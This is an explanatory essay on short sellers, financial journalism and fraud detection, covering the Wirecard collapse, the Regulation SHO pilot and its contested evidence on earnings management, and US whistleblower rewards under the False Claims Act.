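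Journalists object that reporters should have no financial interest in the companies they cover. Most newsrooms forbid business reporters to trade shares in those companies, because a reporter who gains from a falling price may leave out facts that favour the company. *Short the stock, print the story*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects that Hunterbrook's fund can profit before anyone outside has checked the reporting. Disclosure helps, and Hunterbrook routinely states its fund's positions, as it did in a November 2026 article on chip exports. But *Hedge fund/news org Hunterbrook didn't disclose its publisher's investment* (Owen, 2024) reports that Hunterbrook criticised a product without mentioning its publisher's stake in a competitor.

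Because the articles rely on public records, readers can check them, which answers part of the objection. But readers still cannot tell how much the prospect of a trade influenced which companies the reporters investigated or which findings they dropped. The fund also deprives the newsroom of its best potential sources, company employees. Axios' *Journalism at hedge funds* (2023) explains that reporters whose work informs trades cannot cultivate contacts inside a company as other journalists can. Employees exposed more of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample than any other outside group.

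### Closures, lawsuits and new entrants

In January 2025 Hindenburg's founder, Nathan Anderson, announced in *A Personal Note From Our Founder* that he was disbanding the firm. He wrote that no particular threat, health problem or personal issue had prompted the decision, and called the work intense and sometimes all-consuming. By then, regulators had brought civil or criminal allegations against nearly 100 people, partly because of Hindenburg's reports, according to Fortune (2025). In *Are famous short-sellers going extinct?*, Schwartz (2025) saw signs that activist short selling was shrinking in Hindenburg's closure and the exit of Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research.

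In fact the number of campaigns rose sharply that year. Diligent, which sells data on shareholder campaigns, counted 166 worldwide in 2025:

| Year | Short campaigns |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 128 |
| 2022 | 98 |
| 2023 | 111 |
| 2024 | 107 |
| 2025 | 166 |

Nine short sellers appeared in Diligent's database for the first time. One of them, BMF Capital, launched 15 campaigns, more than any of the established firms on Diligent's watchlist. About three quarters of all campaigns were against US companies, and technology was the most common sector.

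Thirty days after a report, the target's shares had fallen by an average of 7.2% in 2025 and 1.3% in 2024. With the position and costs in the earlier example, a seller who covered after 30 days would have made about $35,000 on the average 2025 campaign and lost about $260,000 on the average 2024 one. Results also varied by firm. Shares in BMF's targets fell by an average of 26% in a month, while shares in Grizzly's rose by 3%.

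Every seller also has to budget for lawsuits. About 6% of the companies in Brendel and Ryans' sample sued or threatened to. In a later count published by Hedge Fund Alpha, 24 of 906 targets (2.6%) sued the short seller. If a defence costs $1 million, the expected cost at that rate is about $26,000 per target. A firm that publishes often and can survive one bad year can afford this, but a single suit could ruin an individual.

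A company may sue over an accurate report, hoping the short seller will withdraw it to avoid the legal bills. Lawyers who defend companies wrote in Fortune (2025) that aggressive responses have sometimes led short sellers to delete or retract a report immediately, but can also backfire. Suing does not seem to restore the share price. By August 2025, all 24 companies in Hedge Fund Alpha's count had done worse than the S&P 500 since the report. That is weak evidence that the reports were right, because short sellers' targets do worse than the market on average anyway.

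### Claims that are not worth shorting

Nobody can short a private company, a charity or a university, however false its claims. Even listed shares may be unavailable or too expensive to borrow, especially in a small company whose founders own most of the stock. Appel and Fos suggest this is one reason hedge funds tend to choose large targets.

The claim also has to matter to investors. If exposing a food company's lie about how much of its packaging it recycles lowered its share price by 2%, the seller in the example would gain $100,000 on the shares after spending $200,000 on research. The seller would also lose money by exposing a serious fraud that investors already suspected, because the share price would have fallen before the research began.

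A correct report doesn't guarantee that the price will fall in time for the short seller to profit. In early 2021, enthusiastic small investors drove up the share price of the video game retailer GameStop, and people threatened some of its short sellers with violence. A short seller whose collateral runs out during such a rise has to buy back the shares at a loss, even if the company's accounts later prove false.

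## The Wirecard fraud and who saw it

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich. It joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, in September 2018 and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020. It was the first company to go bankrupt while in the index, according to *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* (Jakubeit, 2021). Short sellers had been betting against Wirecard since the mid-2000s, and the *Financial Times* (FT) had questioned its accounts since 2015. The German authorities investigated both the short sellers and the newspaper.

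### The business that did not exist

When a shopper pays by card, a company called an acquirer passes the money to the merchant and keeps a fee. Acquirers need a licence. Wirecard had one in Europe through its own bank, but said it relied on partner companies elsewhere. It said that it found the merchants, that the partners processed the payments, and that it paid the partners a commission. Wirecard recorded the whole fee as its own revenue. The three largest partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

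Invented sales normally leave a gap in a company's books, because no cash arrives. Wirecard hid the gap by saying that trustees held the cash from its partner business, as security for its promise to cover partners' losses on the payments they processed. Its balance sheet could therefore show a growing amount of cash that never passed through its ordinary bank accounts. By June 2020 the trust accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets.

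The accounting firm KPMG later found that the partners had actually paid about €85 million into Wirecard's own accounts from 2016 to 2018, while Wirecard had lent them about €250 million. The insolvency administrator found that Wirecard had reported pre-tax profits of €1.9 billion between 2015 and early 2020, but had lost €740 million excluding the Asian operations.

### What an outsider could check

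Wirecard's published figures gave some reason for suspicion. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a review of the German authorities by the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA), shows that Wirecard's reported revenue rose from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018. Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were between 26% and 30% of revenue every year. Jakubeit describes payment processing as an industry with fierce price competition in which large firms have an advantage, and Wirecard ranked only 82nd in the world. Its high, steady margin was therefore worth investigating, although a small company might earn one honestly.

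In April 2019 the FT reported from internal documents that three partner companies had supplied more than half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings. The rest of the company, which then had nearly 3,800 employees, was earning almost nothing. Reporters who visited the partners' addresses found a largely unstaffed office suite in Dubai and, in the Philippines, a partner that shared its office with a tour bus company.

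Another set of leaked documents named 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through the Dubai partner in 2016 and 2017. The FT tried to contact them and found that eight had gone out of business by the time Wirecard recorded the payments. Another 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

Wirecard's purchases were also odd. In 2015 it agreed to pay more than €300 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. The seller, a Mauritius fund with unknown owners, had bought the most important of the businesses for $37 million six weeks before.

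None of this proved that the trust accounts were empty. Only the banks could confirm whether they were, and banks would not normally discuss a customer's balance with a reporter or a short seller.

### Twelve years of warnings

In 2008 representatives of a German association of small shareholders accused Wirecard of manipulating its balance sheet. They turned out to have bet on a fall in the share price. Wirecard commissioned a special report from the accounting firm EY, which then became its auditor.

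In April 2015 the FT reporter Dan McCrum began a blog series called "House of Wirecard", which questioned the accounting for the partner business and later the Indian purchase. In February 2016 two short sellers, Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl, published a 101-page report under the name Zatarra Research. They set a target price of zero, and the shares fell by more than a fifth.

Zatarra was right about the target price, but its report did not describe the fraud that brought Wirecard down. It mainly alleged money laundering, using material from 2006 to 2010, and its only direct claim about the accounts was about the Indian purchase. Prosecutors later concluded from a witness's account that Wirecard's managers had decided on the fraud in late 2015. If so, the critics of 2008 cannot have detected that fraud, though they may have been right about something else.

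A whistleblower later gave the FT documents from Wirecard's Singapore office. They included a preliminary report by a law firm that Wirecard had hired, which found evidence of forged and backdated contracts. The FT published its first story about the documents on 30 January 2019. The share price fell from €167 to €108 in two days, and the Singapore police raided the office the following week. Wirecard denied the allegations, sued the newspaper and announced in March that the law firm's final report had found only minor accounting errors.

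The FT published the client list in October 2019. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit, which took six months and reportedly involved 40 people and cost €10 million. KPMG said in April 2020 that it could not verify most of the profits Wirecard had reported for 2016 to 2018, because Wirecard had not produced bank statements for the trust accounts. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found nothing incriminating.

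EY then asked the banks in the Philippines directly. On 16 June it told Wirecard that the documents confirming the €1.9 billion were forgeries, and it refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency nine days later.

### Why the official checkers missed it

EY had better access than anyone else outside the company. It approved the accounts without reservation for every year from 2009 to 2018, the last of them in April 2019, three months after the first Singapore story. Wirecard deceived it with forged documents, but GlobalCapital's *It should not have been left to journalists and short sellers* (2020) asks why an auditor could not have visited the same offices as the reporters, or phoned the banks. EY also had a conflict of interest common to auditors, because Wirecard paid it and could replace it.

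The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private organisation with about 15 staff and a budget of €6 million a year, was responsible for examining listed companies' accounts. It was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts when the FT series began, because Wirecard's turn had come up in its rotation. The panel told ESMA that it did not know about the articles at first. It had no FT subscription, and the German press had not covered the articles.

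The panel heard about the Zatarra report and asked Wirecard to explain why the allegations were unfounded. Wirecard replied that EY had looked into them. In September 2016 a whistleblower sent the panel a detailed analysis of the partner business, noting that debts that should have been in the subsidiaries' accounts seemed to be missing. The panel closed its examination that December without finding an error.

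ESMA concluded that the panel should have been more sceptical and done more to test the allegations. The panel replied that the law had set it up to find mistakes, with the company's cooperation, and had given it no power to investigate forgery. It also said that the accounts it examined were for 2014, before prosecutors say the fraud began. This is a fair defence of its conclusion about 2014, but it does not explain why the panel did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017 after receiving the whistleblower's analysis.

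BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, supervised Wirecard's bank but not the parent company, which it classified as a technology business. Under German law, BaFin could ask the panel to examine the parent's accounts, but could take over the examination only if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the findings, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about the panel's work. In February 2017, the German business magazine *Manager Magazin* described a €250 million puzzle in Wirecard's accounts. BaFin asked the panel whether the article changed its view. The panel said no, and BaFin did not request another examination until February 2019.

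The panel responded to that request by putting only one investigator on the case, according to FT reporting cited by Jakubeit. In October 2019 the panel decided to wait for KPMG.

The authorities also treated each other's inaction as evidence. In assessing the Zatarra report, the panel took into account that EY had approved the latest accounts and that BaFin was investigating the short sellers. BaFin in turn relied on the panel's finding that the accounts were sound. These seemingly independent checks all depended on EY, which had not yet asked the banks.

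Munich's public prosecutors investigated Wirecard over money laundering in 2010 and found no wrongdoing. In December 2015 they raided its offices at the request of the US Justice Department. According to BaFin, the raid turned up nothing new. After the Zatarra report, the prosecutors began investigating the short sellers.

### The investigation of the critics

Wirecard's lawyers wrote to BaFin on 1 April 2016 to ask whether it was acting against short sellers, and BaFin confirmed the same day that it was investigating possible market manipulation. Six weeks later it sent prosecutors a 45-page report on 37 investors. BaFin accepted that Zatarra's report was factually accurate but called it misleading because it left out anything in Wirecard's favour. BaFin cited share purchases by the chief executive, Markus Braun, as a sign of confidence in the company. Focus Malaysia's *Germany’s long, lonely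 campaign*, a Reuters investigation based on confidential files, describes the case.

The prosecutors asked Britain's financial regulator for help. British officials told them that trading patterns and anonymous emails were not enough for a search warrant, but the Germans carried on. Earl says that when he rang BaFin's whistleblower line in January 2017 and mentioned Wirecard, the person who answered claimed to speak little English, and hung up when he called again. Prosecutors dropped the case against him in 2018, and the one against Perring in March 2020 after he agreed to donate to charity.

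On 18 February 2019, less than three weeks after the first Singapore story, BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. According to Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin publishes short selling ban in Wirecard AG* (2019), this was the first time BaFin had used this power, which the EU's short-selling rules allow when there is a serious threat to market confidence. BaFin argued that more short selling could cause excessive swings in Wirecard's shares and unsettle the wider market. ESMA approved the ban. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two FT journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists.

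BaFin had some grounds for suspicion. In December 2018 prosecutors had sought a penalty against Perring for market manipulation, which seemed to confirm that Wirecard had already been attacked once. In early February 2019 the prosecutors passed on a claim from Wirecard's lawyer that journalists at the news agency Bloomberg had demanded €6 million and threatened to join the FT in publishing negative stories. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, later called the prosecutors' information "compelling evidence" and said that the ban was meant to protect the market as a whole. The Irish Times' *Wirecard scandal leaves German regulators under fire* quotes him as calling it "utter nonsense" to describe the affair as Frankfurt against London. BaFin had also requested the examination of Wirecard's accounts three days before the ban, so it did not investigate only the critics.

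But the extortion story appears to have been invented. Wirecard's lawyer had no credible witness, and the prosecutors seem to have passed the claim on without checking it. Germany's central bank told BaFin before the ban that it saw no danger to the wider market. By the time BaFin filed its complaint against the journalists, Singapore police had raided Wirecard and prosecutors there were investigating eight of its subsidiaries, so BaFin knew the FT's central report was accurate.

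BaFin told ESMA that it could not report Wirecard to prosecutors based on newspaper articles alone, because the law required specific evidence. Yet it had reported the short sellers on evidence that British officials considered too weak to justify a search. The difference was partly legal, because BaFin could investigate market manipulation itself but had to leave the accounts to the panel. It was therefore easier for BaFin to investigate why someone had published an allegation than whether it was true.

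Jakubeit adds another explanation, which he calls home-country bias. National regulators answer to governments that want domestic companies to succeed, and BaFin reported directly to the finance ministry. BaFin remarked in a memo on the 2016 trades that the suspects were mainly British and Israeli, and noted in its order banning short sales that many of the positions were held abroad. Jakubeit does not claim that BaFin's managers set out to protect Wirecard. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered, but thought that BaFin's frequent, detailed reports to the ministry created a risk of interference.

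Both the ban and the complaint reassured investors, some of whom kept shares they might otherwise have sold. ESMA never assessed this harm. Its review covered financial reporting and excluded short selling, including the ban ESMA had approved. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, objected that ESMA had not looked at how BaFin handled the press's warnings. This was only partly fair, since ESMA did criticise BaFin for failing to request an examination between 2016 and 2018, and found that BaFin's accounting team had missed important articles.

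### What being right was worth

Suppose a short seller sold Wirecard shares at €42 in February 2016, just before the Zatarra report. The table uses share prices from Jakubeit and leaves out borrowing fees.

| When the seller covers | Share price | Gain or loss per share |
|---|---|---|
| After the Zatarra report, February 2016 | €33 | +€9 |
| Before the first Singapore story, January 2019 | €167 | −€125 |
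| Two days after that story | €108 | −€66 |
| After the KPMG report, April 2020 | €98 | −€56 |
| Insolvency, 25 June 2020 | €3.50 | +€38.50 |

A seller who had shorted 100,000 shares would have had a loss of €12.5 million in January 2019, and would have needed collateral to cover it. The position was still losing money after KPMG failed to find the profits. The seller would have made a profit by covering at once or by holding for more than four years. GlobalCapital cites an estimate that the eight hedge funds with the largest disclosed short positions made over $1 billion from the collapse, but many of those who had bet against Wirecard earlier must have closed their positions at a loss.

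The short sellers helped by keeping the question of fraud open, and Zatarra drew attention to the Indian purchase. But the evidence that ended the fraud came from people with access to internal documents or bank records. An unpaid insider supplied the Singapore documents, the FT got a list of clients from leaked files, KPMG could demand bank statements, and EY could check with the banks. The FT's reporters did the work of a paid adversary in about 50 stories, but had no stake in the share price.

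Wirecard is a single case, and it is famous because the critics were right. It is therefore not evidence of how often short sellers expose fraud or how often they accuse honest companies. Dyck and colleagues' count is better evidence of how often they expose fraud.

### Reforms and the trial

The German government published a reform plan in October 2020. Parliament passed the main changes the next year, and in 2022 BaFin took over the panel's work, with powers to carry out forensic audits and demand information from third parties. The finance minister replaced Hufeld. BaFin also banned its staff from trading, after it emerged that Wirecard had been the share they traded most and that some members of the team that monitors market abuse had traded it too. Jakubeit argues that national regulators still have reasons to protect national companies despite these changes, and recommends a single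 European supervisor. A European body might be less protective of a German company, but ESMA approved BaFin's ban on shorting Wirecard.

Braun has been in custody since July 2020, and his trial began in Munich in December 2022. By April 2026 the judges had heard more than 220 witnesses, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process*. Braun denies wrongdoing. He says the partner business was real and that others, led by his fellow board member Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds without his knowledge. Marsalek fled to Russia. One of Braun's two co-defendants, Oliver Bellenhaus, has confirmed the main charges and is the prosecution's chief witness.

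On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge called Braun's claim that he was a victim "speculation". Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the court had found no sign of real business with the partners or of the theft Braun describes. The judge also warned that the court could confiscate nearly €39 million from Braun if it convicts him.

The court plans to deliver its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to the news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that in early December the prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted, and Braun had asked for a full day for his final statement. Whatever the court decides, about 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

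## Does the threat of short selling deter false accounts?

Prosecutors say Wirecard's managers decided on the fraud in 2015, about seven years after short sellers first publicly attacked the company. The risk of exposure did not stop them. It may well stop other managers, but deterrence is much harder to observe than detection, because no scandal follows when a company keeps honest accounts for fear of short sellers.

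### Why counting frauds is not enough

Suppose that 90 companies in a market commit fraud and a third of them are exposed, causing 30 scandals. Short sellers then arrive and raise the chance of exposure to a half. If the higher risk deters a third of the dishonest managers, 60 companies commit fraud and half of them are exposed, again causing 30 scandals. Fraud has fallen by a third, but the number of scandals is the same.

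Comparing companies that attract heavy short selling with companies that attract little doesn't help much either. Short sellers look for suspicious accounts, and Karpoff and Lou found that they concentrate on companies that have misstated theirs, so a simple comparison would suggest that short selling makes companies dishonest. The comparison can also exaggerate deterrence, because shares in large companies are often easier to borrow, and large companies may have better accountants. Researchers can adjust for size and other traits they can measure, but not for managers' honesty, so they need a change in the ease of short selling that is unrelated to the companies themselves.

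### The Regulation SHO pilot

The SEC created such a change in 2005. Since 1938, US rules had restricted short sales while a share's price was falling. On the New York Stock Exchange, the "uptick rule" barred short sales below the last price, and also at the last price if the most recent price change was a fall. In an example from *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024), the last trade was at $28.05 and the highest offer from a buyer is $28. An ordinary seller can accept the $28 at once, but a short seller has to wait for someone to pay $28.05. The Nasdaq exchange had a weaker version called the bid test.

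Under Regulation SHO, the SEC suspended both price tests for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of some 3,000 US shares. It announced the pilot in July 2004 and ran it from 2 May 2005 to 5 July 2007. Officials ranked the shares on each exchange by trading volume and put every third one in the pilot, according to the textbook chapter *Natural experiments revisited*. Whether a company came third or fourth in the ranking had nothing to do with its accounts, so the selection was close to random. Black and colleagues reconstructed the two groups and counted 985 pilot companies and 1,969 others, which served as controls.

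When the pilot ended, the SEC abolished the price tests for every company. If the threat of short selling deters manipulation, then from 2005 the pilot companies should have manipulated their accounts less than the controls did, and the difference should have disappeared after July 2007.

### How researchers measure manipulated earnings

Since most manipulation stays hidden, researchers usually look for traces of it in the published accounts. They start with accruals, the part of a company's earnings that has not arrived as cash. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts towards this year's earnings and next year's cash. Honest companies have accruals too, but a manager can inflate earnings by recording sales too early or bad debts too late.

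Researchers therefore estimate how large a company's accruals would normally be and treat the rest as "discretionary". In a common version of the method, the estimate is

normal accruals = *a* + *b* × (1 ÷ assets) + *c* × (growth in sales − growth in unpaid customer bills) + *d* × (property, plant and equipment)

with accruals, sales, bills and property all measured as a share of the company's assets a year earlier. The coefficients *a* to *d* come from companies in the same industry and year. Subtracting unpaid bills keeps invented credit sales from passing as ordinary growth.

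For example, suppose a company with $1 billion in assets reports earnings of $80 million but takes in $30 million in cash from its business. Its accruals are $50 million, or 5% of assets. If the formula predicts 3%, its discretionary accruals are 2%. Some researchers then subtract the discretionary accruals of a similarly profitable company in the same industry. If that company's figure is 0.5%, the final measure is 1.5%.

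This evidence does not prove manipulation. Formulas of this kind explain only 10 to 12% of the variation in companies' accruals, so most of the accruals classed as discretionary may have an innocent cause. The measure can still show an average difference between two large groups if its errors are about the same in both.

### The evidence for deterrence

*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) is the best-known study of the pilot's effect on accounts. It compared 388 pilot companies with 709 controls, all with data for every year from 2001 to 2010. During the pilot, discretionary accruals at the pilot companies fell by 1% of assets relative to the controls, or $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. Pilot companies also became less likely to narrowly beat their earnings targets, another common sign of manipulation. Both measures returned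 to their earlier levels after the pilot.

Fang and colleagues also measured detection separately from deterrence by counting frauds that had begun before the pilot, which the pilot could not have deterred. Pilot companies were more likely than controls to be caught for these older frauds after the price tests ended.

If both results are right, short selling exposes old frauds and discourages new ones. A summary published by HKUST (2020), a university in Hong Kong, goes further and says a study of the pilot found less financial fraud at pilot companies. Accruals are not enough to show that fraud fell, because a manager can legally shift earnings between years.

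A greater threat of short selling might also make managers less open. Li and Zhang (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, used the same pilot and found that managers responded by making their forecasts of bad news less precise. Vague forecasts give investors less to check, even if they aren't false.

### Did the pilot change short selling?

The uptick rule was a weak restriction by 2005. Black and colleagues point out that it typically delayed a short sale by minutes, while an investor who thinks a company's accounts are false may hold a position for months. US exchanges had also cut the smallest possible price change from 12.5 cents to one cent, so a short seller could sell after a much smaller rise. Trading venues that handled about 40% of the volume in Nasdaq shares did not apply the bid test.

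The SEC's economists found in 2007 that lifting the tests increased the volume of short sales but not short interest, which counts only positions still open. This suggests that the extra sales came mainly from traders who buy back quickly. Black and colleagues followed short interest from 2003 to 2007 and also found no clear increase from lifting the tests. Short interest rose by about four percentage points of outstanding shares at all companies during the pilot, and by only 0.04 points more at pilot companies, a difference well within the range of chance. They found no reliable difference in share prices either.

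Fang and colleagues' explanation requires only that managers feared short selling, not that it increased. Black and colleagues searched for signs of this fear in the business press and in letters to the SEC. Of 23 comments from organisations on the proposed pilot, 20 were favourable, and none came from an individual company outside finance. By contrast, US accounting rule-makers received more than 700 letters of opposition when they proposed in 1993 to count employees' stock options as an expense. In December 2006 the *New York Times* wrote that the news media had "virtually ignored" the plan to abolish the price tests. The articles that Fang and colleagues cited as evidence of a "huge backlash from managers and politicians" came from the financial crisis of 2008, after the pilot had ended.

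This is good evidence that there was no widespread alarm, but weaker evidence about the managers who matter most here, those who were inflating earnings, because they would be unlikely to tell the SEC that short sellers worried them. Another study of the pilot does cite a letter to the SEC whose writer argued that many companies were concerned about their share prices. The timing is harder to explain, because the apparent effect on accruals was largest in 2007, after managers had had two years to notice that short interest at their companies was no higher than elsewhere.

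### Running the analysis again

Black and colleagues then repeated the analysis of accruals. They fixed their methods in a written plan before running any calculations, and they kept companies that lacked data for some years, which gave them 2,099 companies instead of 1,097. They estimated that discretionary accruals at pilot companies rose by 0.3% of assets instead of falling, but the rise was too small to distinguish from zero.

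Fang and colleagues posted a reply in January 2020 and released their data and computer code. Black and colleagues reproduced the original result with the same data and choices, but small changes made it disappear. For example, Fang and colleagues had matched each company with one that was similarly profitable in the previous year. Matching on the current year's profits instead left no significant effect. The accruals of the pilot companies and controls had hardly changed during the pilot, and the difference came from the companies matched with them.

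The two teams also disagreed about the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Fang and colleagues put it at 0.4% of assets, so a fall of 1% looked unlikely to be chance. Black and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random sets of imaginary pilot companies from their own data and measuring the "effect" for each set. These imaginary effects typically differed from zero by almost 0.9% of assets, so a fall of 1% would not be unusual by chance.

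Black and colleagues report 142 versions of the test, using four measures of accruals. Only four versions were statistically significant, and barely so. But in just 23 versions, accruals moved in the opposite direction to the one Fang and colleagues predicted. A completely arbitrary result would not be so lopsided, though the evidence is limited because all the versions use overlapping data and one chance pattern could tilt most of them the same way.

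The new estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the old one. Its standard error of 0.8% implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1.3% of assets to a rise of about 1.9%, which includes the 1% fall that Fang and colleagues reported. Black and colleagues showed that the evidence for deterrence is fragile, but they did not rule deterrence out. They concentrated on accruals, so their results are weaker evidence on whether the pilot exposed older frauds, though it is unclear how it would have done so without an increase in short interest.

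They had similar trouble with three other studies of the pilot. One had found that auditors charged pilot companies about 5% more, supposedly because they feared lawsuits after a short seller's attack. Only four of 78 versions of that test gave a significant result. In *The Road to False Positives*, a related paper, Black and colleagues conclude that the original researchers must have made choices that affected their results but that their articles did not explain.

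### Hundreds of tests on one experiment

Researchers have also reused the pilot many times, which is a separate problem for every study based on it. In 2019 the economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed a study that had used it to show that short selling reduces share price crashes. A reader then pointed out that more than fifty other studies had used the same experiment, as the blog recounts in *The Danger of Reusing Natural Experiments* (2019).

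Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. This requires an estimate at least about 1.96 times its standard error, a ratio called the *t*-statistic. The 5% applies to each test separately, so if the pilot had no effects and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one would look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

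The simplest correction divides the 5% significance limit by the number of tests. Suppose researchers test five outcomes, and the probabilities of seeing such results by chance are 0.4%, 1.2%, 3%, 20% and 60%. The first three are below 5%, so each would look significant on its own. With five tests, the limit falls to 1%, and only the first result is still significant.

This method is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as a company's sales and profits are. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations with real company data to calculate more suitable limits. The table shows these limits for a randomised experiment, beside the chance of a false result if the tests were independent and each used the ordinary limit.

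| Outcomes tested so far | Chance of at least one false result | *t*-statistic needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.54 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.76 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.98 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.41 |

Heath and colleagues collected 434 outcomes that researchers had tested on the Regulation SHO pilot. The original articles reported 219 of them as significant. After correction for multiple testing, between 21 and 33 remained significant, depending on the method and the order in which the tests were counted. The first published study had tested 28 outcomes, so every later result needed a *t*-statistic of at least 3.07 to count as significant after correction. The fall in accruals that Fang and colleagues reported has a *t*-statistic of about 2.5, below that threshold.

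If the pilot had no effects, about 22 of 434 tests should look significant by chance, so repeated testing alone cannot explain all 219 results. Some of the remaining results may reflect real effects, but researchers also tend not to publish tests that find nothing, and the choices that Black and colleagues describe can make a weak result significant.

Heath and colleagues argue that tests of audit fees should affect how much we trust a result about accruals, because policymakers read the results together as evidence of what the pilot did. They say the SEC relied largely on such studies when it abolished the price tests. They also tried an order that favours the effects the pilot was most likely to have, starting with short selling itself, then share prices, then companies' decisions. Four measures of short-selling activity passed, including the number of trades, but no measure of short interest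 did.

The correction also rejects some real effects. In simulated experiments with 293 outcomes, ten of them with real effects, the ordinary limit detected all ten, along with about 15 false effects. The corrected limit detected eight real effects and, on average, less than one false effect. A result that fails the correction may therefore still be true, but it needs support from outside that pilot.

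### Evidence from other countries

Comparisons across countries could provide some of that support. In a study of whether short selling weakens political pressure on companies to hold back bad news, Deng, Jiang and Young (2017) cite one such comparison, by Massa, Zhang and Zhang (2015), as evidence that short sellers improve companies' reporting. These comparisons cover much larger differences in short selling than a delay of a few minutes. But a country that makes short selling easy may also have stricter auditors, more active courts and a freer press, any of which could make accounts more honest.

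China lifted its ban on short selling in stages, so researchers can compare companies that are subject to the same laws but whose shares became available to short sellers at different times. Lifting a ban is also a far bigger change than dropping the uptick rule. The comparison is weaker if the authorities chose large or heavily traded shares first, because those companies might have changed in other ways over the same years.

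Share price crashes can happen when a company has been hiding bad news. According to the Cato Institute, studies of crashes that compare countries or use rule changes in mainland China and Hong Kong have not produced a consensus, because institutions, investor protection and law enforcement differ so much. It presents research using the Regulation SHO pilot as a way round this problem. *Short-Sale Constraints and Corporate Investment* argues instead that doubts about the pilot make tests in new settings necessary. A nationwide ban such as South Korea's would be a poor setting for such a test if it began and ended for every company at once, because there would be no similar companies outside the ban for comparison.

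### A test that could settle it

The case that short selling deters false accounts is plausible but weak. It rests on a sensible theory, a contested result from one experiment, and comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways. The evidence that short sellers help detect fraud is somewhat better, because it also includes the individual cases that Dyck and colleagues traced.

Repeating the pilot with more companies would not be enough. To detect an effect 80% of the time, an experiment needs a standard error no larger than about a third of the effect. The smallest effect that Black and colleagues' data could detect that often is about 2.2% of assets, more than twice what Fang and colleagues reported. Detecting a fall of 1% of assets would take roughly five times as many companies, or about 10,500, which is three and a half times the number in the Russell 3000.

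A better experiment would change something that matters more to investors who research fraud, such as the cost of borrowing shares or the risk that the lender demands them back. It would also measure false accounts directly. In Gujarat, repeating the pollution readings showed whether audits had become more honest, not just whether more cheats were caught. Auditors could similarly check a random sample of companies in each group. If 10% of companies normally had false accounts and the threat of short selling cut that by a third, about 1,100 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference, assuming that the auditors found every false account.

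Full investigations on that scale would be unaffordable, since KPMG's work on Wirecard alone reportedly cost €10 million. The auditors could instead check one item that is cheap to verify and hard to explain away if false, such as the reported cash balances, which they can confirm with the banks. This check would have caught Wirecard, though it would miss many other kinds of fraud.

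## Whistleblower rewards and suits on the government's behalf

An employee may already know what a short seller would need months to find out, but usually has no legal way to make money from it. Two US programmes are exceptions, qui tam suits under the False Claims Act and the SEC's payments for tips about violations of securities law. Together they awarded whistleblowers about $390 million in the year to September 2025.

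### How a qui tam suit works

The relator files a complaint under seal, hidden even from the defendant, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The department then investigates. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it, sometimes for years. During that time the relator cannot talk about the case and may still be working for the company.

If the department joins the suit, its lawyers take over and the relator helps them. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. The department can also ask the court to dismiss a suit, even if the relator objects. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, a penalty for each false claim, and the relator's legal costs.

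Suppose a hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, $4 million for scans it never performed. Damages are triple the loss, or $12 million. The relator gets 15 to 25% of this if the government joins the case, or $1.8 million to $3 million. A relator who wins alone gets 25 to 30%, or $3 million to $3.6 million. The larger share may not make up for the lower chance of winning. If that chance is 80% with the government's help and 40% without it, a relator who receives the middle of each range can expect about $1.9 million if the government joins and $1.3 million if it declines.

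This reward is large compared with the harm. This relator would receive 45 to 90% of the government's loss, while the short seller in the earlier example gained a thousandth of the fall in the company's value.

### What the suits bring in

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act also reached a record $6.9 billion, including $5.3 billion from qui tam suits. However, about $2.8 billion of the total came from three verdicts that were still under appeal in January, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Without them, the total would have been about $4.1 billion, less than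 in four earlier years.

The amounts in this table come from the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*:

| | Government joined | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam recoveries, 1987–2024 | $50.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Rewards to relators, 1987–2024 | $8.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Rewards as a share of recoveries | 17% | 24% |
| Qui tam recoveries, 2025 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
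| Rewards to relators, 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
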